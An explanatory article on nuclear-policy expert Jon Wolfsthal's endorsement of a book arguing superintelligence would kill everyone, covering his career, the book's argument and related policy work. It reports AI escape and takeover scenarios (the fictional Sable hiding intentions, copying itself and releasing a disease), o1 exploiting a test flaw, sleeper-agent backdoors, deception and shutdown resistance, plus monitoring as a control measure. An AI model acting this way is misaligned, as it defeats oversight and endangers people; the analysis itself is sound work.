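# Jon Wolfsthal's endorsement of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and his view of superintelligence risk

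## Who is Jon Wolfsthal, and what does the book he endorsed argue?

Jon Wolfsthal is an American specialist in nuclear arms control who served on President Obama's National Security Council staff. In June 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman artificial intelligence would kill every human being. His endorsement was a promotional blurb in which he agreed with their main point. Little, Brown published the book on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about such systems for about two decades.

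Wolfsthal's blurb drew notice because warnings of extinction by AI had until then come mostly from computer scientists, philosophers and people who already knew MIRI's work. In MIRI's *New Endorsements for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a post about early reactions to the manuscript, the writer was surprised by praise from Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and "even more surprised" by the response of national security professionals. The post lists Wolfsthal first among them.

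### A career in nuclear weapons policy

Wolfsthal has spent his career working to limit nuclear weapons, secure the material used to make them, and keep more countries from getting them (nonproliferation). According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2023 announcement, *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*, he was a civil servant at the US Department of Energy from 1995 to 1999. For part of that time he was the on-site nuclear monitor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme, and the deal needed outside monitors at the site.

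From 2009 to 2012, Wolfsthal advised Vice President Biden on nuclear security and was a director for nonproliferation on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. He helped negotiate New START and secure its ratification. The treaty capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces and let each side inspect the other's. He also worked on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, which set out the role of US nuclear weapons. Outside government, he held posts at several think tanks and wrote *Deadly Arsenals*, a survey of weapons of mass destruction, with Joseph Cirincione.

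MIRI printed two White House titles under Wolfsthal's name, both for the same job, which he held from 2014 to 2017. "Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs" is a rank on the president's staff, two steps below the national security adviser. The "Senior Director for Arms Control and Nonproliferation" runs the National Security Council's office on the subject, brings the State, Defense and Energy departments to a common position, and prepares decisions for the president. *Jon Wolfsthal*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's profile of its former scholar, describes him as the most senior White House official on arms control, nonproliferation and nuclear policy in those years.

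Wolfsthal joined the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington think tank founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project, in October 2023. FAS is still best known for its public count of the world's nuclear arsenals, but the Global Risk programme, which Wolfsthal came to direct, covers more than nuclear weapons. Federation of American Scientists' *Global Risk* describes the programme's subject as threats that "could permanently cripple or destroy humanity", and gives nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and asteroid impact as examples. By March 2025, when FAS announced a new associate director under Wolfsthal, the programme's core areas also included AI and national security (Federation of American Scientists, 2025).

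It is unclear whether he still has the job in late 2026. The latest dated confirmation is from 27 January 2026, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) listed him as the head of FAS's global risk work and as one of the board members who set the clock. The federation's press releases from March to November (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) do not mention him. This is weak evidence that he has left, because nearly all of them concern other matters, such as extreme heat, federal data, new board members and a union contract. However, one release in May marked the end of the federation's project on AI and global risk.

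Wolfsthal's record gives him authority on only some parts of the book. He knows how governments come to accept a danger, and how they write and police an agreement about it. But the book's case depends on how a neural network acquires its goals, and the 2023 announcement, which covers nearly thirty years of his work, lists nothing on AI.

### What the book means by superintelligence

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. People mainly dispute which tasks count and how reliably a system must do them. *Superintelligence*, or superhuman AI, means AI that exceeds human ability in virtually every intellectual domain.

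The book is about superintelligence, meaning a machine far better than any person at almost every problem of predicting what will happen or steering events toward a particular outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as a combination of these two abilities. A system that merely matched a good programmer or lawyer would be AGI by many definitions but would fall well short of superintelligence.

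*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. It differs from misuse, where the danger comes from the user's goals, as when a terrorist gets a chatbot to help with a weapon. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a scenario in which everyone dies even though the users and the company may all mean well.

### The argument, step by step

The first premise concerns how companies make modern AI. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and when it fails they can usually find the faulty line. To make a large language model, engineers instead start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set more or less at random. A training program feeds in some text, measures how badly the network predicted the next word, works out which tiny change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes all those changes at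 once. It repeats this over trillions of words. Later rounds use the same kind of adjustment to reward correct solutions, or answers that people rate highly. The engineers understand this procedure very well but have no comparable understanding of what the finished weights do. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call AI "grown, not crafted".

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* next argues that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it behave as if it wants things. "Wants" here implies nothing about feelings. A chess program "wants" to protect its queen in the sense that it keeps finding moves that do so. One of the book's examples is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a hidden string of text. Because of a mistake by the testers, the server had not started. The model found another opening in the test system and started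 the server with an instruction to output the string, which gave it the answer. This is decent evidence that training for success makes a model persistent, but it is not evidence of misaligned goals, since o1 was trying to get exactly what the testers had asked for.

The book's argument depends heavily on its third step, that *you don't get what you train for*. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but humans came to want things that used to go along with that, such as sweet food and sex. Once they had the technology, they invented sucralose and contraception, which someone who knew only the selection pressure would have had great trouble predicting. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to be helpful will similarly instil a tangle of drives that produce helpful behaviour in training, but no longer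 do so once the system is powerful enough to have new options. Its makers could then learn little from good behaviour in tests, because many different sets of drives fit the same results.

The analogy is suggestive, but an obvious weakness is that AI developers can to some extent inspect their systems and correct them partway through, which evolution could not do. AI researchers who reject the book's conclusion probably disagree with it mainly about how much that helps.

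Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would be fatal to people even if those goals seemed harmless, because almost any open-ended goal goes better with more energy and matter, and people are using some of both. People could also interfere with its goals by switching it off or building a second superintelligence to compete with it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a machine would aim to keep human beings alive, free and well only if someone had managed to give it that very specific aim, so their argument doesn't require it to hate people.

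The book next argues that humanity would lose the conflict. The authors are confident of that outcome but not of how it would happen, just as a novice playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing any of the moves in advance. They illustrate one possibility with a story in which a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable. Sable hides its intentions, copies itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. The argument doesn't depend on those details, but it does require that an AI confined at first to computers have some way to win. Readers who doubt that will find the chess comparison less persuasive, since a chess program starts the game with a full set of pieces.

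The last premise explains why the authors do not expect engineers to solve this problem by trial and error, as they solve most others. Developers can experiment on weak systems for as long as they like, but they cannot truly test whether their methods work on a system able to kill everyone until they build one. If the methods fail then, nobody will survive to learn from the failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to nuclear reactors, and to Chernobyl in particular. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and *k* is the ratio of one generation's size to that of the generation before. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Operators can control a reactor because a small share of neutrons, about 0.65 per cent for uranium-235, emerge seconds late. While *k* stays between 1 and roughly 1.0065, the power climbs slowly enough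 for operators to respond. Above that range, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. The process is therefore fast and self-amplifying, with a narrow gap between useful and disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligence would have all of these properties, and that its makers would have nothing like the theory that reactor engineers had, which was itself not enough to prevent the explosion at Chernobyl.

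### A conditional claim

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if any group, anywhere, builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. The claim is conditional, as the title indicates. It gives no date and does not predict that anyone will build a superintelligence, so a person could accept it fully and still think extinction unlikely because they expect governments to step in first.

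The qualification about techniques leaves open the possibility of a safe superintelligence in principle, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody is close to knowing how to make one. The "anyone" in the title includes careful companies and democratic countries, so in their view there is no point in the right side winning the race.

### The halt, and its nuclear models

The authors conclude from this that all work toward superintelligence must stop everywhere, under an international agreement backed by force, because a halt in one country would only move the work to another.

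The authors want governments to check compliance by monitoring hardware. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of firms can make, in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town. Governments would gather all such computing power in places where monitors from several signatory states can watch what it runs. Since nobody knows how much would be enough for a fatal system, the authors would set the limit very low and make it a crime to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. If a state built an illicit data centre and ignored every warning, they say other states must be ready to destroy the data centre, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power.

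In November 2025, well after Wolfsthal's endorsement, MIRI's technical governance team turned the idea into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so an unregistered cluster within the rules could not reach it quickly.

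Much of the book's proposal resembles nuclear arms control, with chips in place of uranium. Inspectors under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because the material is hard to make and the plants are hard to hide, whereas the knowledge of how to build a bomb is hard to keep secret. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" also cites the Cold War as a reason for hope. Many well-informed people after 1945 expected a nuclear war, and the book argues that it did not come partly because leaders on both sides understood that they would not survive one themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, hope that leaders who understood superintelligence would reason the same way.

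The parallel with nuclear weapons is imperfect, and one difference favours the book's case. States always have a reason to cheat on nuclear agreements, because a bomb is useful to the state that owns it. If the book is right, a superintelligence is useful to nobody, and a government that believed this would have no motive to build one in secret. But governments would first have to be persuaded of the danger, whereas nobody needed persuading that nuclear weapons work.

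Arms control has also been easier because a bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium. No one knows of a similar minimum for computing power, and better algorithms let smaller, less visible clusters do the same work, so the book proposes restricting research as well as chips. The world has also survived the failure of arms control in North Korea, but the book argues that it would not survive the equivalent failure with AI. The freeze that took Wolfsthal to Yongbyon broke down in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

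## What exactly did Wolfsthal say about the book?

Wolfsthal's endorsement has a short version of 28 words and a long version of about 70. In the short one, he calls the book "a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation" and tells the world's governments to recognise the risks and take "collective and effective action". MIRI published this version on 18 June 2025. It comes first on the main page of praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, ahead of Bernanke's.

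The long version of Wolfsthal's endorsement is on the fuller praise page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He starts by calling the level of policy discussion about AGI "dangerously low". He then says that if AGI leads to human annihilation, "the imagined benefits of building AGI mean nothing", and remarks in passing that the authors "make a compelling case it almost certainly will". He ends by predicting that the incentives for companies to build superintelligence "will win the day" unless governments recognise the risks and start acting together.

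The publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a third wording. It matches the short version except that its first sentence has a subject (the book) and a verb ("makes a compelling case"). It is unclear which version came first or who made the changes.

### What differs between the versions

All the versions contain the words "almost certainly", which is about as confident as the authors are. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, explains that the book's title isn't meant to express complete certainty. It compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend. It puts the danger at "very high probability".

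The short version omits most of Wolfsthal's reasons. Its readers learn that governments must act, but not why companies wouldn't stop on their own or why the promised benefits of AI don't settle the matter. It also omits the remark about policy discussion, which is the part of the endorsement closest to Wolfsthal's own expertise.

The last sentence also changes from a prediction to a demand. In the long version, Wolfsthal predicts what companies will do if governments fail to act, leaving readers to infer that governments should act. In the short version, he says they "must".

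The short version also has "superhuman AI" where the long one has "AGI", which, taken literally, is a different claim. Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI because of "how much people disagree about what it means". At a September 2025 forum described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), for example, one speaker defined AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers limited only by computing power, and another as a system that could greatly speed up AI research.

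The short version of Wolfsthal's endorsement fits the book better than the long one. If AGI means AI about as capable as a skilled person, Wolfsthal credits the authors in the long version with a claim they don't make, that human-level AI would itself almost certainly kill everyone. But he switches from "AGI" to "superintelligence" from one sentence to the next without comment, so he was probably using the two words loosely for the same thing, or thinking of AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence.

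### Does "a compelling case" mean that he believes it?

People sometimes call a case compelling without accepting its conclusion. Wolfsthal never writes that he agrees with the book or expects the outcome it predicts, so "compelling" could be only a comment on the quality of the argument.

Wolfsthal's endorsement seems to express at least partial agreement with the book. He wants governments to "recognize" the risks, which implies that the risks are real. In the long version, he gives the book's argument as his reason for dismissing the benefits of AGI, which would be odd if he thought the argument was merely well made. According to MIRI, he also "enthusiastically shared" the book's announcement on LinkedIn.

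None of this shows how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone could call the book compelling and want governments to recognise the risks whether they put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent or 95 per cent. Wolfsthal uses "almost certainly" to describe what the authors have argued, and he gives no estimate of his own.

### The long version as an argument

The long version is compressed, but it contains most of an argument:

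1. If AGI kills everyone, the benefits of building it are worth nothing.
2. AGI almost certainly will kill everyone.
3. So the benefits of building AGI are almost certainly worth nothing.
4. Companies have incentives to build it anyway, and will do so unless governments take collective and effective action.
5. So governments should take such action.

The final step is explicit only in the short version. It also depends on the premise that some effective action is available with acceptable downsides. Wolfsthal doesn't defend this premise, and a blurb would hardly have room for a defense.

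The first premise is hard to dispute. Ten years of better medicine would arguably have been worth something to the patients, but that benefit is small compared with everyone dying afterward.

The second premise rests entirely on the book, and most critics would object to it. Kraus calls the book's case "not a knockdown argument", because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would win, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. For example, cheap language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes and look for signs of plotting, and laboratories could make it much harder for an AI to steal its own weights. Kraus also sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AI that is safe to study and AI that can kill everyone. Without such a break, engineers could use each generation of AI to make the next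 one safer. These objections make "almost certainly" hard to defend, though they don't show that the book is wrong.

The fourth premise is in some tension with the second. If building superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, the company's owners and staff won't live to enjoy the profits. So the incentives can only "win the day" if the companies don't believe the book, or if each believes that a rival will build superintelligence anyway. A company that believes the latter would expect stopping to sacrifice its profits without saving anyone. This would explain why Wolfsthal asks for *collective* action, since a single government could restrain only the companies within its reach.

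Governments may also not be the only ones who can slow AI development. Courts, insurers or a company's own engineers might do so, and Kraus expects that job losses, scams or an act of bioterrorism could alarm the public long before superintelligence arrives. But public alarm would probably have to lead to government action to have much effect, so this weakens the book's pessimism more than it weakens Wolfsthal's conclusion.

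### Would a smaller probability do?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on "almost certainly". Suppose that a superintelligence built today would save one billion lives if it went well, and would kill all eight billion people alive if it went badly. Let *p* be the probability that it goes badly. The expected number of lives saved, in billions, is then

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 8 = 1 − 9*p*.

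This is negative whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. The expected loss is 7.55 billion lives at 95 per cent, and still 0.8 billion at 20 per cent, which is far from certainty.

At a 5 per cent risk, building now looks better than never building, with an expected gain of 0.55 billion lives. Waiting some years would be better still if it forfeited a fifth of the benefit but reduced the risk to 1 per cent, because the expected gain would then be 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 8, or about 0.71 billion lives. Counting future generations, who would never exist if everyone died, would strengthen the case for waiting.

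Wolfsthal can conclude that governments should act without being nearly certain of extinction. Kraus, who rejects the authors' confidence, still thinks that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. But Wolfsthal's claim that the benefits "mean nothing" holds only if extinction is nearly certain. At a risk of 5 per cent, the benefits matter a great deal, and they are the reason anyone would consider taking the risk.

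How drastic the action should be also depends on whether disaster is nearly certain. The calculation assumes that waiting is safe and reliable, but a ban would be worth much less if it risked a war or if only the careful developers obeyed it. Someone who put the risk at 5 per cent might reasonably support compulsory safety tests but oppose bombing a data centre.

### What he left out, and a later statement

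Wolfsthal gives no date for superintelligence and no probability of his own in any version of the blurb. He doesn't mention the worldwide halt the book proposes, or any treaty. "Collective and effective action" would cover a halt, but also much milder measures, such as common safety standards.

Wolfsthal has since gone further by signing a statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that funded the Federation of American Scientists' work on AI and global risk. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. Fortune (2025) covered the statement on 22 October, four months after MIRI published the blurb. Wolfsthal's comment appears in FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers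 and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), but Hardin does not say when Wolfsthal signed.

In his comment, Wolfsthal rejects the idea of a struggle between "doomers and optimists" and calls AGI a common challenge for humanity. He writes that until developers and their funders know that such a technology "cannot escape human control, it must not be unleashed". This puts the burden of proof on the people building it. He uses the term AGI in support of a statement about superintelligence, which suggests that AGI is simply his usual word.

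His comment is weaker than the statement in two ways. "Unleashed" could mean released to the public, which would leave a company free to build a superintelligence and study it in the laboratory. The statement would prohibit development, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could escape from the laboratory. Wolfsthal's test also depends on what developers and funders know, whereas the statement requires agreement among scientists and the public. His signature is better evidence of what he supports than one verb in a short comment, so he seems to favour a conditional prohibition.

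The FLI statement still differs from the book's programme in that it doesn't mention chips, inspections or force. Its signatories don't all describe it the same way. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Wolfsthal also still hopes to "enjoy the benefits of AI and AGI". This is consistent with the blurb, in which the benefits are worthless only if AGI kills everyone.

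### The other national security endorsers

MIRI's June announcement included blurbs from three other people with national security careers. Of the four, only Wolfsthal says the book makes a strong argument that superintelligence would cause human extinction.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, writes that he is "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction". He concedes this may be "a failure of imagination" and still wants prudent steps against the worst case. His position is close to the low-probability version of the argument above. He is also more explicit than Wolfsthal about the book's proposals, which he says "deserve serious consideration", though he describes them as "global guardrails and risk mitigation", which is milder than the enforced worldwide halt the book proposes.

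Suzanne Spaulding, who led the part of the Department of Homeland Security that became the government's main cybersecurity agency, says the issue demands attention. She adds that readers needn't agree with the book's "prediction or prescriptions" to find it thought-provoking. She doesn't say whether she agrees with them.

R.P. Eddy, a director on President Clinton's National Security Council, tells readers to "demand the guardrails". His blurb in MIRI's announcement opens with "I wish this wasn't real", and on the publisher's page he writes that "Humanity is funding its own delete key". He clearly accepts that there is a danger and warns readers about it, but he offers no opinion on how good the book's argument is.

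The wording of these blurbs also varies from page to page. The main praise page omits Spaulding's remark about not having to agree, which makes her look closer to the authors than she may be. On the publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's audiobook, Shanahan's blurb lacks the admission about his imagination, so he seems more firmly sceptical. That page doesn't include Wolfsthal's blurb. Some of the cuts work against the book, so they were probably made mostly for length.

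In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a supplement to the book, Soares lists the short version of Wolfsthal's blurb alongside blurbs published after June by Fiona Hill, a former senior director on the National Security Council, and Emma Sky, a former adviser to the commander of US forces in Iraq. Sky praises the authors' "credibility, clarity and conviction", but presents the danger as their argument. Hill's view seems closest to Wolfsthal's. She calls the book "serious" in every respect and an "urgent plea for us to step back from the brink of self-annihilation", which suggests that she thinks humanity is near that brink. But she attributes the claim that AI could eliminate people to the authors' "chilling analysis", and gives no view on how likely it is.

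## Why did a nuclear policy specialist take up extinction by AI?

Wolfsthal does not seem to have publicly explained why he endorsed the book. MIRI says only that his LinkedIn post about it was enthusiastic. Harris's *Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons, AI and Climate Crisis Move Doomsday Clock* includes part of a radio interview he gave in early 2026. In that part, he mentions AI once, in a list of disruptive technologies that also includes disinformation and man-made pandemics, and then talks about nuclear treaties. He does not mention the book or superintelligence.

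His work at FAS shows what he was reading and discussing around the time of the endorsement, but not why he gave it. The closest he has come to an explanation is a short paper on AI and nuclear weapons from June 2025, the same month as the blurb.

### The grant and the funder

The Federation of American Scientists announced on 11 September 2024 that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would fund an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, autonomous weapons and cybersecurity (*FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*). FLI was by then best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in advanced AI development.

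Wolfsthal, whose programme ran the project, said in the announcement that "No one fully understands what AI will do for us or to us". He hoped to guard against the bad outcomes and get the most from the good ones. Nine months later he called the case for near-certain annihilation compelling. He may have changed his mind, but people rarely predict extinction in a press release about a grant, so the earlier remark is a poor guide to what he thought in 2024.

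The physicist Max Tegmark, president of FLI, which paid for Wolfsthal's AI project, endorsed the book even more warmly than Wolfsthal did. On Yudkowsky and Soares's praise page for the book, Tegmark calls it "the most important book of the decade" and describes the competition to build smarter-than-human machines as a "suicide race".

FAS says in the project's reports that the views are the authors' own and may not reflect those of the funders. But FAS and FLI worked closely together. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote one of the three background papers in the project's first report.

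The grant probably helps explain why Wolfsthal spent so much of 2025 with people who worry about superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that he wrote something he didn't believe, because the money went to FAS rather than to him, and the reports it paid for on nuclear weapons and AGI contain nothing as strong as his blurb.

### His writing on AI and nuclear command

At the project's first workshop, on 27 February 2025, thirty officials, academics and analysts discussed AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A state uses these systems to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. The American system has more than 250 separate programmes and controls more than 3,700 weapons. Specialists sum up its purpose as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be available to the president and nobody must ever be able to use them without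 proper authority.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the United States already uses AI in parts of NC3, mainly to process signals and early-warning data. The participants saw little danger in using it to predict when a component will fail, but they worried much more about software that helps leaders decide whether to launch.

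Supporters of such software hope that faster analysis will give a president more time to think. The participants pointed out that it could instead leave less time. If the analysis arrives sooner, everyone may expect the decision sooner too, which would speed up the whole conflict.

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't fully solve this, because people tend to trust machines over their own judgement. Aguirre's paper gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported several American missiles in flight. Petrov guessed correctly that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Aguirre doubts that many people would do the same, especially with a more impressive machine and only a few minutes to decide.

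The participants knew of no American guidance for judging which uses of AI in NC3 are acceptable. Wolfsthal told Politico, in a remark quoted by Futurism, that as far as FAS could tell, the Pentagon had "no standing guidance" on whether or how to put AI into these systems. In the defence act for 2025, Congress set out the principle that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people act to carry out a president's decision. But an engineer could not use that principle to approve or reject a particular piece of software. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans should control nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what control means.

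Wolfsthal also told Wired, as PC Gamer reports, that he worries someone will insist on automating parts of the system and so create weaknesses "that an adversary can exploit". Bad software in the wrong part of the system would be enough to cause any of these dangers, even if it were no smarter than a person, so his work on NC3 doesn't directly support the book's argument.

He comes closer to the book in the last background paper of the June report, which he signed alone. Most of the paper is about how to approach the debate. He complains that experts argue for or against combining AI and nuclear weapons in a "theological" way, and finds that they agree far more when they discuss particular uses. He suggests starting with the uses that nearly everyone thinks carry "unacceptable or unknowable" risks, and keeping AI out of those.

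Wolfsthal is wary of letting software choose whether a screen shows a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected", which conveys much more urgency. A larger example is the "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. Mobile missiles and submarines have made this very hard. If AI made them easy to find, Russia or China might believe that such a strike was possible, whether or not any president intended one.

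In the final paragraph he turns from nuclear systems to AI in general and writes that one can imagine "powerful AI agents behaving outside of their design parameters with potentially disastrous consequences". He notes that AI systems have already deceived their users in some controlled experiments, and says that such distant risks "may be closer than they appear". One footnote has an access date of 14 May 2025, so someone was still working on the paper about a month before MIRI published the blurb.

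In another paper in the report, Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson, an AI policy specialist at FAS, present milder versions of several of the book's premises. They write that AI models learn their behaviour from data and can act in ways their designers did not expect, and that even experts often can't explain a particular output. They add that AI agents sometimes meet a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose.

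By June 2025, Wolfsthal had put his name to much of the book's starting point. But an imaginable disaster is far from an almost certain annihilation, and neither paper tries to argue from one to the other. Some of the evidence is also weaker than it sounds. One of the three works he cites on deception concerns "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they meet a hidden trigger that an attacker has planted. This shows that a model can conceal bad behaviour, but not that it would develop any by itself.

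Wolfsthal warns against calling AI in nuclear systems simply "good or bad", yet he endorsed a book that makes one sweeping claim about every possible superintelligence. His category of unknowable risks may explain this. If nobody can work out how a superintelligence would behave, his own rule is to keep it out of the world until somebody can. This rule requires no estimate of the risk's probability. In a later comment for FLI, he similarly said that AGI must not be "unleashed" until its makers know it cannot escape human control. Wolfsthal has not drawn this connection himself.

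### The AGI roundtable

On 18 September 2025, two days after the book came out, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Future of Life Institute brought about 80 people, including Democratic congressmen Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, to the US Capitol to discuss AGI. When FAS published its account in January 2026, it named Wolfsthal as the project's leader, but Stephenson wrote all the background papers. Participants were not allowed to reveal who said what, so outsiders can't tell which of the views were Wolfsthal's.

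The participants discussed four kinds of risk. AI could help people without training to make biological weapons, and it could speed up military research and cyberattacks. It could also upset the balance of power between states, making them more likely to misjudge one another.

The last was *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. The participants expected this to look more like a long pattern of behaviour that is hard to notice or interrupt than a single error. Several warned that a system built to pursue goals in a competitive market might deceive people or resist shutdown if that helped it reach those goals. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in the book, but they go further and conclude that humanity would lose.

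Many of the participants doubted that the United States should start a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, as a congressional commission had recommended in 2024. The government ran all of the original project in secret, whereas private companies do most AI research, in several countries and often in the open. These participants therefore thought a state project to build AGI would be impractical and might make matters worse.

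FAS drew six policy options from the day:

- define advanced AI by what it can do, with warning signs to watch for
- give the government the means to test AI systems itself
- rehearse emergencies, including loss of control, in war games
- set up secure channels through which AI companies can report incidents
- create a central office for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
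- work more closely with allies.

None of these would halt AI development, or even pause it. But the forum was looking for "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking however AI turns out. A worldwide halt could not pass that test, because it would be hugely expensive if the danger turned out to be small. The list is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone in the room, including Wolfsthal, privately wanted a halt. It does suggest what FAS thought Congress would be willing to discuss.

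The participants also described AI at the time as mainly a tool that depends on human direction. This was reasonable in September 2025, when by Stephenson's account the best systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. He added that the length of task they could handle was doubling every seven months. Two more doublings would bring it to a full working day by November 2026, and AI agents have at least kept up with that pace. The worry about loss of control was explicitly about systems more autonomous than those of 2025, so it is more pressing now than at the meeting.

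### The Doomsday Clock

Wolfsthal has also sat on the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, and a photograph in Newsday (2026) shows him and three other members unveiling it in January 2026. The board moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the part of the board's statement that deals with AI, covers the use of opaque software in nuclear decisions, the spread of disinformation and the design of new pathogens. It does not cover human extinction caused by superintelligence.

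The board took an invention that doesn't exist yet very seriously. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' main statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), warns about "mirror life", bacteria that scientists would build from mirror images of natural molecules. Such cells might escape the normal limits on their growth, spread through every ecosystem and kill vast numbers of people. The board asks governments to take all feasible steps to prevent their creation, which is roughly what the book asks for superintelligence. On AI, the board asks for much less. It wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military use, especially in nuclear command.

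One likely reason for the difference is that scientists from nine countries had jointly urged that nobody make mirror bacteria. AI researchers have no comparable agreement, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

This is only weak evidence of Wolfsthal's opinion. Specialists in several fields wrote the statement together and had to choose wording they could all accept. He may have wanted a paragraph on superintelligence and failed to get it, or he may never have suggested one. He has also signed FLI's call for a prohibition, so the statement can hardly mean he thinks the subject is unimportant.

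In October 2026 the Bulletin published a fuller case for worrying about present systems, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. In it, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could set off a nuclear war by worsening the blind spots in human judgement, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. Others think even this danger is exaggerated, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start such a war "anytime soon".

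If Slovic and Lin are right, someone who works on nuclear weapons has good reason to study AI even if the book is wrong. Wolfsthal's years of work on AI and nuclear command therefore don't show that he was already worried about superintelligence. The two concerns are compatible, but the same few officials have to divide their attention between them.

A colleague of Wolfsthal's who also began in nuclear nonproliferation came away from the FAS project with a different emphasis. In a reflection for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the colleague concludes that AI mainly changes the speed and scale of existing risks, whereas Wolfsthal treats AI in the blurb as a danger in its own right.

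### What carries over from nuclear policy

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) devoted its last nuclear roundtable, in February 2026, to what people working on AI can learn from the nuclear age. In the acknowledgements of its March report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), FAS thanks Wolfsthal as the "former Director" of its global risk work, so he had left that job by then and the report's conclusions are not his. They are still a good test of how far his experience applies to superintelligence.

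One habit that carries over from nuclear policy to AI is planning for a catastrophe that has never happened. Nobody can calculate the chance of a full nuclear war from past cases, because there are none, yet governments spend heavily to prevent one. Someone with Wolfsthal's career would not find it strange to ask governments to act against an unprecedented danger.

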